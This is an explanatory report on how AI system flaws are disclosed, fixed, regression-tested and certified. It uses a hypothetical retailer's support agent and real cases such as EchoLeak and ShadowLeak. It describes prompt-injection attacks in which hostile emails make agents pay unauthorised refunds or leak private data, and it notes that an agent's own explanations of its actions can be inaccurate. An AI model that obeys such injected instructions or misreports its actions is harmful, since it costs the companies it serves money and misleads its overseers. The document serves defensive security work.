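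They propose narrower NDAs with exceptions for governments and other affected developers, published grading criteria, appeals to an independent expert, and year-round reporting channels. Most of these changes would cost little compared with building a new institution. Independent appeals would be the hardest to arrange, because few people can judge both a jailbreak and the biological information it reveals, and the company would have to trust them with both.

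### What a safe harbour protects

Researchers can break the law by testing a system without permission, even if they mean to help its owner. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish research that follows its rules. CISA offers sample wording in which the company treats the research as authorised and "will not recommend or pursue legal action". The company also promises to make its authorisation known if somebody else sues the researcher.

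That promise covers only what the retailer controls. The retailer can't stop its model provider from suing or guarantee that a court will accept its view of the research. CISA's sample doesn't mention accounts, though an AI researcher may worry more about losing an account than about being sued. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and a ban can end the research without a court case. The retailer should therefore promise researchers that it will leave their customer accounts open, and warn them that its provider may have different rules.

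Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but only 18% of the others. A safe harbour usually depends on following the policy, so a policy that excludes jailbreaks may offer no clear protection to someone who looks for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give this as another reason researchers may keep their findings to themselves.

Before FLARE-AI, its researchers had argued that good-faith AI research deserved legal protection and that disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security flaws. In 2024 several of them took part in a workshop on independent AI evaluation, which led to the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, workshop participants called for standardised AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies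 and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws.

Legal protection makes it safer to look for a flaw, a disclosure programme gives the finder somewhere to report it, and a standard report format lets several companies use the same report. The retailer can provide the first two by publishing a short policy, but it can't create a standard for the whole industry.

### One report for many companies

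FLARE-AI aims to be a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including security researchers who used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found.

The tool's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone gathering evidence, so if the user answers yes to the last question, the tool stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities. Other users see only the questions relevant to their case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

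FLARE-AI then produces a report that both people and software can read. The user can download it without giving a name or leaving a copy on the server, or choose which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. There is no evidence yet that it gets flaws fixed faster.

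Making it easy to send a report to many recipients also makes leaks more likely, because each extra recipient could break the embargo. Some possible recipients are public databases, so a careless choice could reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. For a dangerous jailbreak, it would be safer to send the report to one coordinator first and let that coordinator decide who else needs it.

CERT/CC can play this role. FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC's case-management system, VINCE, where its staff and an AI security team at the same institute review reports. If a report warrants it, they contact the affected companies, and they can issue CVE identifiers and public notes about the flaw. They can also check whether a weakness reported in one product also exists in others.

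People can also report directly to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description, and the conditions an attack needs. Reporters can use a pseudonym and be credited in anything CERT/CC publishes. The form was built for ordinary software, so someone reporting a model's behaviour should add how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. CISA has its own new platform, VINCE-NT, and reports meant for CISA must go there after 17 November 2026.

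Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would check who was submitting reports, grade every jailbreak on one scale, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and help researchers publish after a limited embargo. It would also pay researchers and publish how long each developer took to fix its flaws, which would let customers compare developers in a way that no current programme does.

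The US government has a clearinghouse with a different purpose, called Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe describes it as a way to coordinate the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities across government and industry. That description would cover a flaw in the retailer's email software, but not a jailbreak that made a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, unless the government broadened the remit.

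A jailbreak clearinghouse would need strong security because it would hold working attacks on many models. Its independence would also depend on its funding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating developers pay for the rewards, but the clearinghouse would then be grading the companies that fund it. Fixing contributions in advance would at least prevent a developer from paying less after a bad grade.

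## How are flaws fixed, and how does a team know they stay fixed?

A hostile email gets an undeserved refund from the retailer's agent in three attempts out of ten. Suppose an engineer makes a repair and resends the email, and the agent refuses. That is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the agent had a 70% chance of refusing without it. Fixing a flaw in an AI system therefore takes more planning than installing a patch and checking it once, and the work starts before anyone reports a flaw.

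### From inventory to closure

The retailer can't tell whether a newly announced flaw affects it unless it knows what it runs. An ordinary inventory lists servers and software libraries, but the support agent's should also list the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the data the agent can read, and each tool with its permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance advises application providers to keep one list for the whole application, including the components inside their suppliers' products. The retailer should add the routes its red team listed by which outside text reaches the agent, so that an engineer who repairs one also checks the others.

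Reports of flaws come from scanners, red teams, outside researchers and staff who watch the live agent. The Alliance recommends a central register that shows each flaw's status, owner, severity and due date. Naming an owner is easy for an outdated library but harder for the refund flaw. The person who wrote the system prompt, the engineer who built the refund tool and the manager who deals with the model provider could each expect one of the others to handle it.

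The retailer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | A hostile email obtains a refund that the policy excludes, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the refund tool |
| Priority | CVSS 6.9, but urgent, because anyone can send the email and each success costs money |
| Immediate step | Staff approve every refund from today |
| Repair | The refund tool checks each order against the policy, within 14 days |
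| Retest | 300 attempts with the email and variations on it, plus 100 ordinary emails |
| Accepted risk | Staff may still believe a false story about damaged goods |
| Signed by | The head of customer service, who will review the decision in three months |

The Alliance advises companies to start from a standard severity score and adjust it for active threats, the importance of the system and the effect on the business. The refund flaw gets a higher priority because of its effect on the business.

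After a repair, the Cloud Security Alliance wants tests to confirm that nobody can still exploit the flaw and that the system works as intended. It includes prompt injection among the tests to repeat but doesn't specify how many times. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggests keeping security test results from before and after a repair, which is good advice for the retailer too. Someone other than the owner should run the retest, since the owner has a deadline to meet.

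A company can accept the remaining risk when it can't remove all of it, or when a full repair would cost more than the flaw. The Alliance asks for a written reason, a signature, compensating measures such as closer monitoring, and a scheduled review. The review is important because the retailer might accept a risk when refunds are capped at £100 and later raise the cap to £5,000. The person who signs should be responsible for the money at stake, which usually rules out the engineer.

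### Six ways to repair the refund flaw

The retailer has several possible repairs, and the quickest ones either don't last or remove the most functionality. The speeds below are rough estimates for a small company that can release software easily.

| Repair | Speed | Effect on the cause | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the feature | Minutes to hours | Closes the route for as long as the feature is off | Everything customers used the feature for |
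| Remove a permission | Hours to days | Leaves the model open to injection but takes away what the attacker gains | Tasks that need the permission |
| Require human approval | Hours to days | Leaves the cause in place and relies on staff to notice attacks | Speed, and the time of the staff who approve |
| Add a filter | Days to weeks | Blocks known attacks and some variations | Honest messages that resemble attacks |
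| Patch the code | Days to weeks | Removes the cause if the cause is in the code | Unusual cases that the new rule doesn't allow for |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Makes the model less likely to obey an attacker, without ruling it out | Other behaviour of the model |

The refund flaw has two causes. The model follows instructions in a customer's email, and the refund tool pays without checking the refund policy. The retailer can remove only the second cause, by programming the tool to look up the order and refuse payment if the return period has ended or the customer has already received a refund. The model may still follow instructions in a hostile email, but the tool will reject its request.

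Code can't tell whether a kettle arrived broken, so claims that depend on the customer's word should go to staff for approval. At two minutes each, 200 claims a day will take staff nearly seven hours. Staff will also make mistakes, as the approvers in Microsoft's red-team tests did. Staff approval is a sensible stopgap for all refunds while engineers write the patch, and a reasonable permanent control for the few that need judgement.

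A filter would be a poor main fix here because it would have to distinguish hostile emails that demand refunds from honest ones, and attackers could keep rewording theirs until one got through. Even a successful filter can block harmless requests. Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked the reported jailbreak, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The retailer could still use a filter to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model.

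Only the provider can retrain the model. A more resistant model would help against attacks the retailer hasn't thought of, but the retailer can't plan its repair around a change that may come in six months or not at all.

Removing a small feature can be a good permanent fix. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant, that let attackers extract data. To fix it, Amazon stopped displaying links in the assistant's answers. Users lost a convenience, but attackers could not bring the links back by rewording the attack.

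Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives a rule for finding the part to remove. An attacker can steal data through prompt injection when a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, however the attacker words the prompt. The retailer's agent has to read strangers' emails and reply to them, so the retailer should restrict the data by letting the order tool return only the sender's own orders. The rule doesn't help with the refund flaw, because that attacker can take money without sending any data out.

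### EchoLeak, from report to publication

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows how long such a repair can take, even at a company with a large security staff. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads its users' emails and documents. The attack combined indirect prompt injection with a way to send data out, so one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak internal information without anyone clicking anything.

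| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Security, a start-up, finds the flaw and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft reserves a CVE number and attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems around the flaw and deploys a full fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory and the CVE record, and Aim publishes its research |

In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) reports that Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw like this. He said Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain the new kind of vulnerability to them. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date the full fix to May, so the repair itself took about four months. Slow delivery probably didn't cause the delay, since Microsoft deploys fixes for hosted products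 as soon as they are ready, without waiting for its monthly update, according to Neowin's *Microsoft explains how it handles security updates for cloud services*.

Microsoft used more than one kind of repair. According to Reddy and Gujral, it began filtering some links and images out of external content. It also reportedly let customers remove Copilot's permission to use external messages in certain contexts. Removing that permission would make a company safer, but Copilot might then miss a supplier's email that the user needed.

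Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or Critical. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, rated it 7.5, or High. The record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that the two differed on only two scoring questions. Microsoft judged that the attack affected systems beyond the flawed one and could alter some data, while NIST judged that neither was true.

The rating made little practical difference to customers because they had nothing to install. Under Microsoft's older rules, they might not even have heard of the flaw. Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers needed to act. OpenAI generally doesn't issue them for flaws on its own servers.

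Customers still had little public information they could use to check the fix. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft described the flaw as critical in its advisory and told customers that a server-side patch was in place. The CVE record has a dash instead of an affected version number, so customers couldn't confirm the fix by comparing versions. After publication, customers could try Aim's attack on their own accounts, but if it failed, that would show only that Microsoft had blocked that attack.

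It was even harder to find out whether anyone had used the flaw earlier, because the attack was designed to leave few signs and made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from. Microsoft stated that the flaw had not affected customers, and three days after publication CISA recorded no known exploitation. Customers had to trust those statements or search their own logs.

ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT, left customers with even less to search. It could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a user's Gmail account, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The data left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer or company network could miss it completely.

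Automated tools can also misread the record of a flaw in a hosted service. On 16 November 2026, GCVE displayed a forecast that gave EchoLeak a 7% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days. That was higher than the forecast for 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. A company that ranked its repairs by this forecast alone would put EchoLeak near the top, even though the company had nothing to fix. Companies should filter out such flaws using the tag that marks them as existing only in hosted services.

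The EchoLeak repair seems to have held, but similar attacks have worked since. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that received a CVE identifier in June 2026. Like EchoLeak, it let attackers extract a user's data through prompt injection, but the user had to click a link. In both attacks, the data left through another Microsoft service that Copilot's security rules allowed.

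Blocking one way for data to leave Copilot evidently left others open. The Next Web concludes that each new attack bypassed protections the previous fix should have established, which is more than its evidence shows. One of the three attacks it counts, Reprompt, targeted the personal version of Copilot, and SearchLeak also depended on separate web flaws. To keep EchoLeak fixed, a team should test the original email and every other route by which outside text could make the assistant send data out.

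### When users have to install the patch

Customers can easily check the fix for some ordinary flaws in AI software, but they have to install it themselves. Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read its memory without a password. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 and probably affected more than 300,000 servers.

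NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, gives the dates. Ollama's developers released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, but their release notes didn't identify it as a security update. Echo, an outside numbering authority, assigned the flaw a CVE identifier on 28 April. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, published its research a week later. For 62 days, the fix was available but users had no CVE identifier from which to learn that they needed it. Attackers had a better chance of noticing the flaw, because Ollama's code is public and anyone could study the changes.

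A user's risk depended on one setting. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, explains that Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer by default. Many people use a documented setting that opens it to the network, and the flawed functions don't require a password. A scanner that reads only version numbers would give both kinds of installation the same warning, so the user has to work out which one is urgent.

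An engineer can confirm the fix by checking the version number, because GitLab's advisory database lists every version before 0.17.1 as affected. Upgrading can't recover data that an attacker has already copied from memory, which could include other users' conversations and passwords for other services. Anyone who ran an exposed server should replace those passwords as well as upgrade.

Ollama could matter to the retailer even though its agent uses a hosted model. One of its developers may have installed Ollama to try out ideas cheaply, with a copy of the system prompt and some real customer emails. The retailer would find that installation only if its inventory covered experiments.

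### How often to repeat a regression test

A version number can't show whether the support agent still resists a hostile email, so the retailer has to keep sending it. A regression test repeats an old attack to check whether a repaired flaw has returned. One run is enough for most of the refund tool's own rules, such as the one against negative amounts. For attacks that go through the model, the number of repeats depends on how small a success rate the team wants to notice. If attempts are independent, the team needs this many to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success:

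| True success rate of the attack | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 30%, as before the repair | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Nine attempts would probably reveal that a repair had done nothing. But if the repair had cut the success rate from 30% to 10%, nine attempts would often miss the remaining flaw, which would still let an attacker collect refunds. The retailer should therefore make about 300 attempts before it closes the entry in its register, and can make fewer in routine checks afterwards.

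The team also has to decide what counts as a failure. Once the refund tool enforces the policy, it should never pay an excluded refund, so a single such payment should fail the test. The test should separately count how often the model attempts an excluded refund. If the team tracked only payments and the tool kept blocking these attempts, the team wouldn't notice that the model had become much easier to manipulate until it gave the model another tool with weaker checks.

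Some of these blocked requests are normal, so a rule that allows none would fail nearly every time. Suppose the retailer stores 50 hostile messages and sends each one 30 times, and each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a blocked request. The next table compares three rules for when to investigate a message.

| Investigate a message after | False alarms in each run of 50 messages | Chance of noticing a message whose rate has risen to 10% | Chance of noticing a rise to 30% |
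|---|---|---|---|
| 1 blocked request | 13 | 96% | Over 99% |
| 2 blocked requests | About 2 | 82% | Over 99% |
| 3 blocked requests | Fewer than 1 | 59% | Over 99% |

The middle rule is reasonable. It flags about two messages in a normal run, and the team can send each one another 300 times to see whether anything has changed. For leaks of customer data, the retailer should investigate after a single success and accept the extra work.

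The whole suite must run again on each new version of the model, because the old results no longer apply to the agent that customers are using. If the new version performs better, the retailer might be able to drop a filter that annoys honest customers.

If the provider offers model versions that don't change, the retailer should stay on one until the new version has passed the tests. This is only a temporary solution, because providers eventually retire old versions. If the provider can change the model without notice, the retailer needs to run a small test every night. With 100 attempts a night, a rise in the rate of blocked requests from 1% to 10% would typically mean about ten blocked requests instead of about one, which somebody would notice the next morning.

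A regression suite is a fixed set of attacks, so even a perfect result covers only attacks the team already knows about. Nasr and colleagues showed that passing such a set is little evidence of resistance to adaptive attackers. Engineers can also tune a filter to catch the stored messages without improving it otherwise. The team should regularly add new attacks and keep some variations hidden from the engineers who make repairs. It should also run the 100 ordinary emails every time.

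### Who fixes what when two companies share the system

When the nightly test shows a change for the worse, the retailer may be unable to repair the cause itself. The division of work depends on where the flaw is:

| Flaw | Who repairs it | What the other company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The order tool releases any order to anyone | The retailer | Nothing |
| The refund tool pays whatever the model requests | The retailer | The provider can train the model to resist hostile emails better |
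| A new model version obeys hostile emails more often | The provider | The retailer stays on the old version or restricts the agent's tools |
| The provider's server exposes stored conversations | The provider | The retailer finds out which conversations leaked, replaces its access keys and warns its customers |
| The software that runs a downloaded model has a flaw | The software's developers write the patch | The retailer installs it |

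The Cloud Security Alliance advises application providers to agree on deadlines with their suppliers for disclosing vulnerabilities and reporting breaches. It also advises them to reassess suppliers regularly, such as when a major version is released, and to be able to patch or roll back quickly. A company that passes a fix along should tell others whose systems depend on it.

A retailer on standard terms can't insist on deadlines, and the provider may reply that its model is working normally. The retailer should therefore make sure it can switch off refunds, change model versions and require staff approval without the provider's help. It should also take the first protective step, whoever is at fault, because it is the one losing money. Microsoft took months to repair EchoLeak, partly because it had to find the right people inside one company, and two companies with different priorities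 could easily take longer.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has made some flaws much cheaper to find, which puts more pressure on the people who repair them. In 2026, the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to look for flaws in the government's public code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the government's account of the trial, reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff salaries.

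The teams built their own tools. One team passed each body of code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work. An agent lowered the rating of one finding after working out that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line of the results and dealt with false alarms. Another team ran conventional scanners, then had a model treat their output as leads, look for ways to combine separate flaws into one attack, and confirm which findings were real. A third team turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into instructions that a model could reuse on other code.

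The findings included critical flaws that let outsiders get past logins, reach data or run their own code. The government fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings, some of which were already known and had other protections around them. The account doesn't give the number of critical findings, the number of false alarms people had to reject or the time repairs took, so the total work involved is hard to estimate.

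Its most useful lesson is that "finding isn't the same as fixing". AI agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and careless searches created extra work for already busy security teams. Suppose the retailer's engineers can check and repair five findings a week, and a new AI scanner raises the number of findings from four a week to twelve. The backlog will grow by seven a week, to 364 after a year. The retailer would do better to limit what it scans, merge duplicates and look for single repairs that close several findings.

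Scanning code would also miss part of the refund flaw. A model reading the retailer's code might detect that the refund tool never checks the policy, but reading code can't show how often the agent follows instructions in a hostile email.

There is little systematic evidence on how long companies take to repair AI flaws. The best available figures come from individual cases:

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Approximate time |
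|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | July 2025 | One business day |
| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Under three weeks |
| ShadowLeak in ChatGPT | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Two months |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | Four months |
| Earlier data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2024 | July 2024 | Five months |
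| Reprompt in Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | Five months |

Six cases are too few for a meaningful average, and they are not a random sample. Researchers usually publish after a company has fixed the flaw, so flaws that nobody fixed are missing. "Repaired" also means different things across the cases. The fix for ChatGPT Agent corrected software faults, while Anthropic's filter made one jailbreak technique much less effective. The four slowest repairs all involved assistants that attackers could use to extract private data, which suggests that these flaws are harder to fix than a single fault in the code.

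The Alliance recommends tracking the average time to repair, but the average can be misleading. If the retailer updates nine libraries in three days each and takes 120 days to fix one injection flaw, its average is about 15 days, which describes none of the ten repairs. Managers who judge engineers by the average will encourage them to add a quick filter and close the entry. The retailer should report library updates and behavioural flaws separately, and reopen the original entry, with its original date, whenever a regression test shows that a flaw has come back.

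## How do test results become evidence that customers and auditors can use?

Suppose a chain of bookshops wants to buy the retailer's support agent to serve its own customers. The retailer has red-team reports, a register of flaws and a nightly regression test, but the bookshops' managers saw none of the work and have no particular reason to believe the retailer's account of it. They can ask for the records and judge them, or rely on an auditor who has examined them.

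### Design and operation

An auditor checks whether a control is suitably designed, so that it would work if people carried it out as planned, and whether it operated effectively throughout the period under audit. SOC 2, a common American report on service companies' security, comes in two types. Type I covers the design of the controls on a single date, while Type II also covers how they operated over several months. The Cloud Security Alliance lists Type II reports among the records that auditors should obtain from model providers.

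The retailer's plan to send 50 stored hostile messages to every new version of the agent is well designed. But if its engineers skipped the tests in November and December because they were busy with Christmas orders, the control did not operate in the months when the agent handled the most refunds, and a Type I report could miss this.

The audit guidelines that the Cloud Security Alliance wrote for application providers call for both kinds of evidence. This table sorts the main records by the question they answer:

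| Work | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | A process that covers attacks in several languages, in images and in code | Red-team reports, and the changes to filters that followed from them |
| Penetration testing | The outside testers' scope, objectives and roles | The latest report, and the status of each finding |
| Checking libraries | A list of components, and a rule that stops a release with a critical flaw | Results of the scans made before each release |
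| Tracking flaws | A process for recording each flaw and notifying the people it concerns | Regular figures on flaws and repairs, which managers have discussed |
| Repair | Priorities based on risk, and formal approval of fixes | An owner, dates and proof of completion for each finding, and a check after deployment |

Many of these audit steps require the auditor to "verify" or "confirm" something without specifying how. The Alliance is more exact about one control for model providers. The auditor obtains a complete list of the models the company developed or changed during the audit period and checks it against the logs of training jobs and deployments. The auditor then picks a representative sample and confirms that each model in it went through adversarial testing before release.

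An auditor could treat changes to the retailer's agent in the same way. Checking the list against the logs is important because a team that forgot to test a change may also have forgotten to list it. The sample also has to be big enough. Suppose the retailer changed the agent 40 times in a year and failed to test four of those changes. An auditor who picks eight changes at random has a 39% chance of missing all four. With only 40 changes, the auditor might as well check them all.

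Auditors also have to decide which records to trust. An agent's written explanation of why it paid a refund may not match what happened. In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) warns that such explanations can provide false assurance. AIUC prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, human approvals and results. At the retailer, the useful record is the refund tool's log, with the order number, the amount and the outcome of the policy check.

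The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) cover companies in the bookshops' position. Under these guidelines, auditors confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits. The bookshops should therefore test the agent with their own refund policy and order database, even if the retailer gives them an excellent report on tests with its own. Auditors also confirm that the people who manage the AI system don't control its assessment. If a supplier has postponed a repair, they look for a formal record of who accepted the risk.

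### What AIUC-1 requires

Few customers have the time or skill to go through a supplier's logs, so several organisations sell certificates based on someone else's examination. AIUC, a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes it as the first standard written explicitly for agents. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements, on subjects from data retention to preventing cyberattacks.

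Six of them involve repeated testing:

| Requirement | What the testers look for |
|---|---|
| B001 | Weakness against hostile inputs, including prompt injection |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as offensive content or deception |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's purpose, such as political discussion |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs that the company has identified |
| D002 | Hallucinations |
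| D004 | Tool calls that take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information |

For the last five, a company must appoint outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. B001's title refers to third-party testing, but its text requires only an adversarial testing programme. The quarterly interval appears in a list of controls that a company "should" have, along with structured red teaming, jailbreak attempts and simulated malicious tool calls. Even so, AIUC-1 is much stricter about timing than the Alliance's matrix, which requires only "periodic" penetration tests.

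In a certification, the company supplies the agent and the records, and an outside auditor accredited by AIUC examines the controls. AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February 2026, and BSI, the British standards company, now also offers the audit of operational controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. A customer would still need to know how many of those prompts were distinct and whether the testers adapted them to the agent.

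AIUC's submission includes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, which makes it easy to apply to the retailer:

| Step | AIUC's example | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An unauthorised refund, or a call to the wrong payment tool | A hostile delivery note obtains a refund that the policy excludes |
| Evidence of the control | Tool permissions, transaction limits and records of tool calls | The refund tool's code, the £100 limit and the log of requests |
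| Independent test | Attempts at unauthorised actions, restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope | Hostile emails and notes, and requests sent straight to the tools |
| Record of the decision | Acceptance criteria, findings, retest, residual risk and conditions of approval | An entry signed by the head of customer service |

In AIUC's example, the company that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not the assessor or the firm that built the tool. A certificate for the retailer's agent would therefore not settle whether the bookshops should buy it, because they may sell £300 art books and have much more to lose from each mistake.

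After a bad result, B001 has the company assign an owner and a deadline to each finding according to its severity, and track the fix. It sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't link a failed test to losing the certificate. The bookshops should ask what result would have stopped AIUC from issuing the certificate. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because a company can hold a valid certificate while its engineers are still working on last month's findings.

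Another requirement, B003, makes such questions harder to answer from public information because it limits what a company should publish about its system configurations and performance metrics, which attackers could use. This precaution is reasonable, but customers may need to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the metrics behind a certificate.

### Scope and independence

Zeltser, a security executive who has long written about compliance certificates, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The company seeking the certificate decides what counts as one, and which of its agents, tools and data flows to include. The retailer could submit a version of its agent that looks up orders but can't pay refunds, then advertise a certified support agent. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026,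 so it evidently sees the need for one.

Sensiba begins its engagements by defining the product or agent under assessment, so a buyer can ask for that definition. Zeltser advises buyers to look for the specific model versions, tools and data flows. If the certificate's scope is given only as "the agent", buyers probably can't tell whether it covers the product they are buying.

His larger concern is independence. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance available to certificate holders. For comparison, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2, and accredited bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. One of these, BSI, is accredited by three national bodies.

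The company under audit also chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products and ratings became inflated. An auditor known for asking difficult questions may lose clients to one who promises a quick result.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents. This is a fair point, but it only applies to certified companies that also buy the insurance. An insurer can also protect itself from a risky agent by raising the premium or excluding some kinds of loss, neither of which protects the agent's customers. And a certificate fee arrives immediately, while a large claim may come years later or not at all.

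In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". This is also a reason not to depend on AIUC alone. If one company tests every agent with similar prompts, a weakness that those prompts don't expose will go unnoticed in all of them.

None of this shows that AIUC's tests are poor. It is sensible, though, to give the test results more weight than the certificate and to have someone else attack the agent as well.

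### STAR for AI, HITRUST and UL

The Cloud Security Alliance runs a programme called STAR for AI. At the first level, a company fills in a questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers in a registry. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the current questionnaire has 320 questions. A higher level adds certification to ISO/IEC 42001 by an outside body. That standard leaves the choice of tests to the company, so customers can't learn even from the higher level how often, for example, a hostile email gets an AI system to issue a refund.

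HITRUST offers AI security certification as an addition to its ordinary security certificates, and reviews its outside assessors' work before certifying. Like AIUC, it both writes the requirements and certifies against them. Under its draft requirements, red teaming is acceptable but not mandatory.

| Scheme | Who examines the company | Attacks on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI, first level | The company itself | Whatever the company chose to do |
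| STAR for AI, higher level | An ISO/IEC 42001 certification body | Whatever the company chose to do |
| HITRUST | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | At least annually under the draft, if the company chose red teaming as its assessment |
| AIUC-1 | An accredited auditor, then AIUC | Quarterly tests by AIUC |

The first level of STAR for AI is cheap and easy to compare across suppliers, so the bookshops could use it to cut a list of twenty suppliers down to three. They then need somebody to have tested the remaining suppliers' products by attacking them.

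UL, an American company best known for testing electrical goods, also sells AI safety certificates. Its *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) let UL write its own criteria for a product when no others exist. The certificates are valid for three years.

### When the model changes

Three years is a long time for a certificate on a product that contains a language model. The retailer's provider might replace the model several times in that period, and the retailer may change its prompts every week. Even quarterly tests leave gaps. If the agent passes a test on 1 March, the provider changes the model on 20 March, and the next test is on 1 June, customers will spend 73 days using a version that no outsider has tested, while the certificate on the retailer's website does not change.

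AIUC-1 deals with part of this problem through two requirements. C002 requires a company to test its system internally before any change that needs formal approval, and E004 requires it to document which changes need that approval. A careless company could therefore write a short list and avoid most of the tests, so an auditor should read the list before looking at any test results.

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a much better list of changes that ought to prompt a new assessment. It includes a new model version, a new system prompt, different tools or permissions, a change in the agent's memory, a new group of customers, and an incident or near miss. AIUC recommends targeted reassessment where a company can show that the change left other parts of the system alone. At the retailer, it might work like this:

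| Change | What to test again | Results that still stand |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a new model version | All 50 stored messages and the ordinary emails, with some new attacks | Requests sent straight to the tools, since their code is the same |
| The refund limit rises from £100 to £500 | The limit itself, and staff approval of refunds | Most tests of the order tool |
| The agent gets a tool for changing delivery addresses | The new tool, and attacks that combine it with the old ones | Direct tests of the refund tool |
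| The bookshops start using the agent | Their policy, database and permissions | Tests of code that both companies share unchanged |

This is cheaper than a full assessment and more likely to happen, but somebody may decide too quickly that a change is harmless. A new model version may request refunds in a form the tool's developers did not expect, so a few direct tests are worth repeating even when a change seems harmless.

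A certificate would be more useful if it listed the exact configuration the testers attacked, the date of the latest test and the changes since then. The bookshops can get most of this by contract. They could require the retailer to tell them about a new model before it goes live and to send the new test results within a week.

### What a system card adds

The retailer depends on its model provider's tests much as the bookshops depend on the retailer's. Large developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, the tests it went through and its remaining weaknesses. A card can help the retailer choose between models, particularly if it reports resistance to prompt injection under stated conditions. It can also help the retailer's red team decide what to test. If the card reports that testers broke the model more easily in long conversations, the team should spend more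 time on those.

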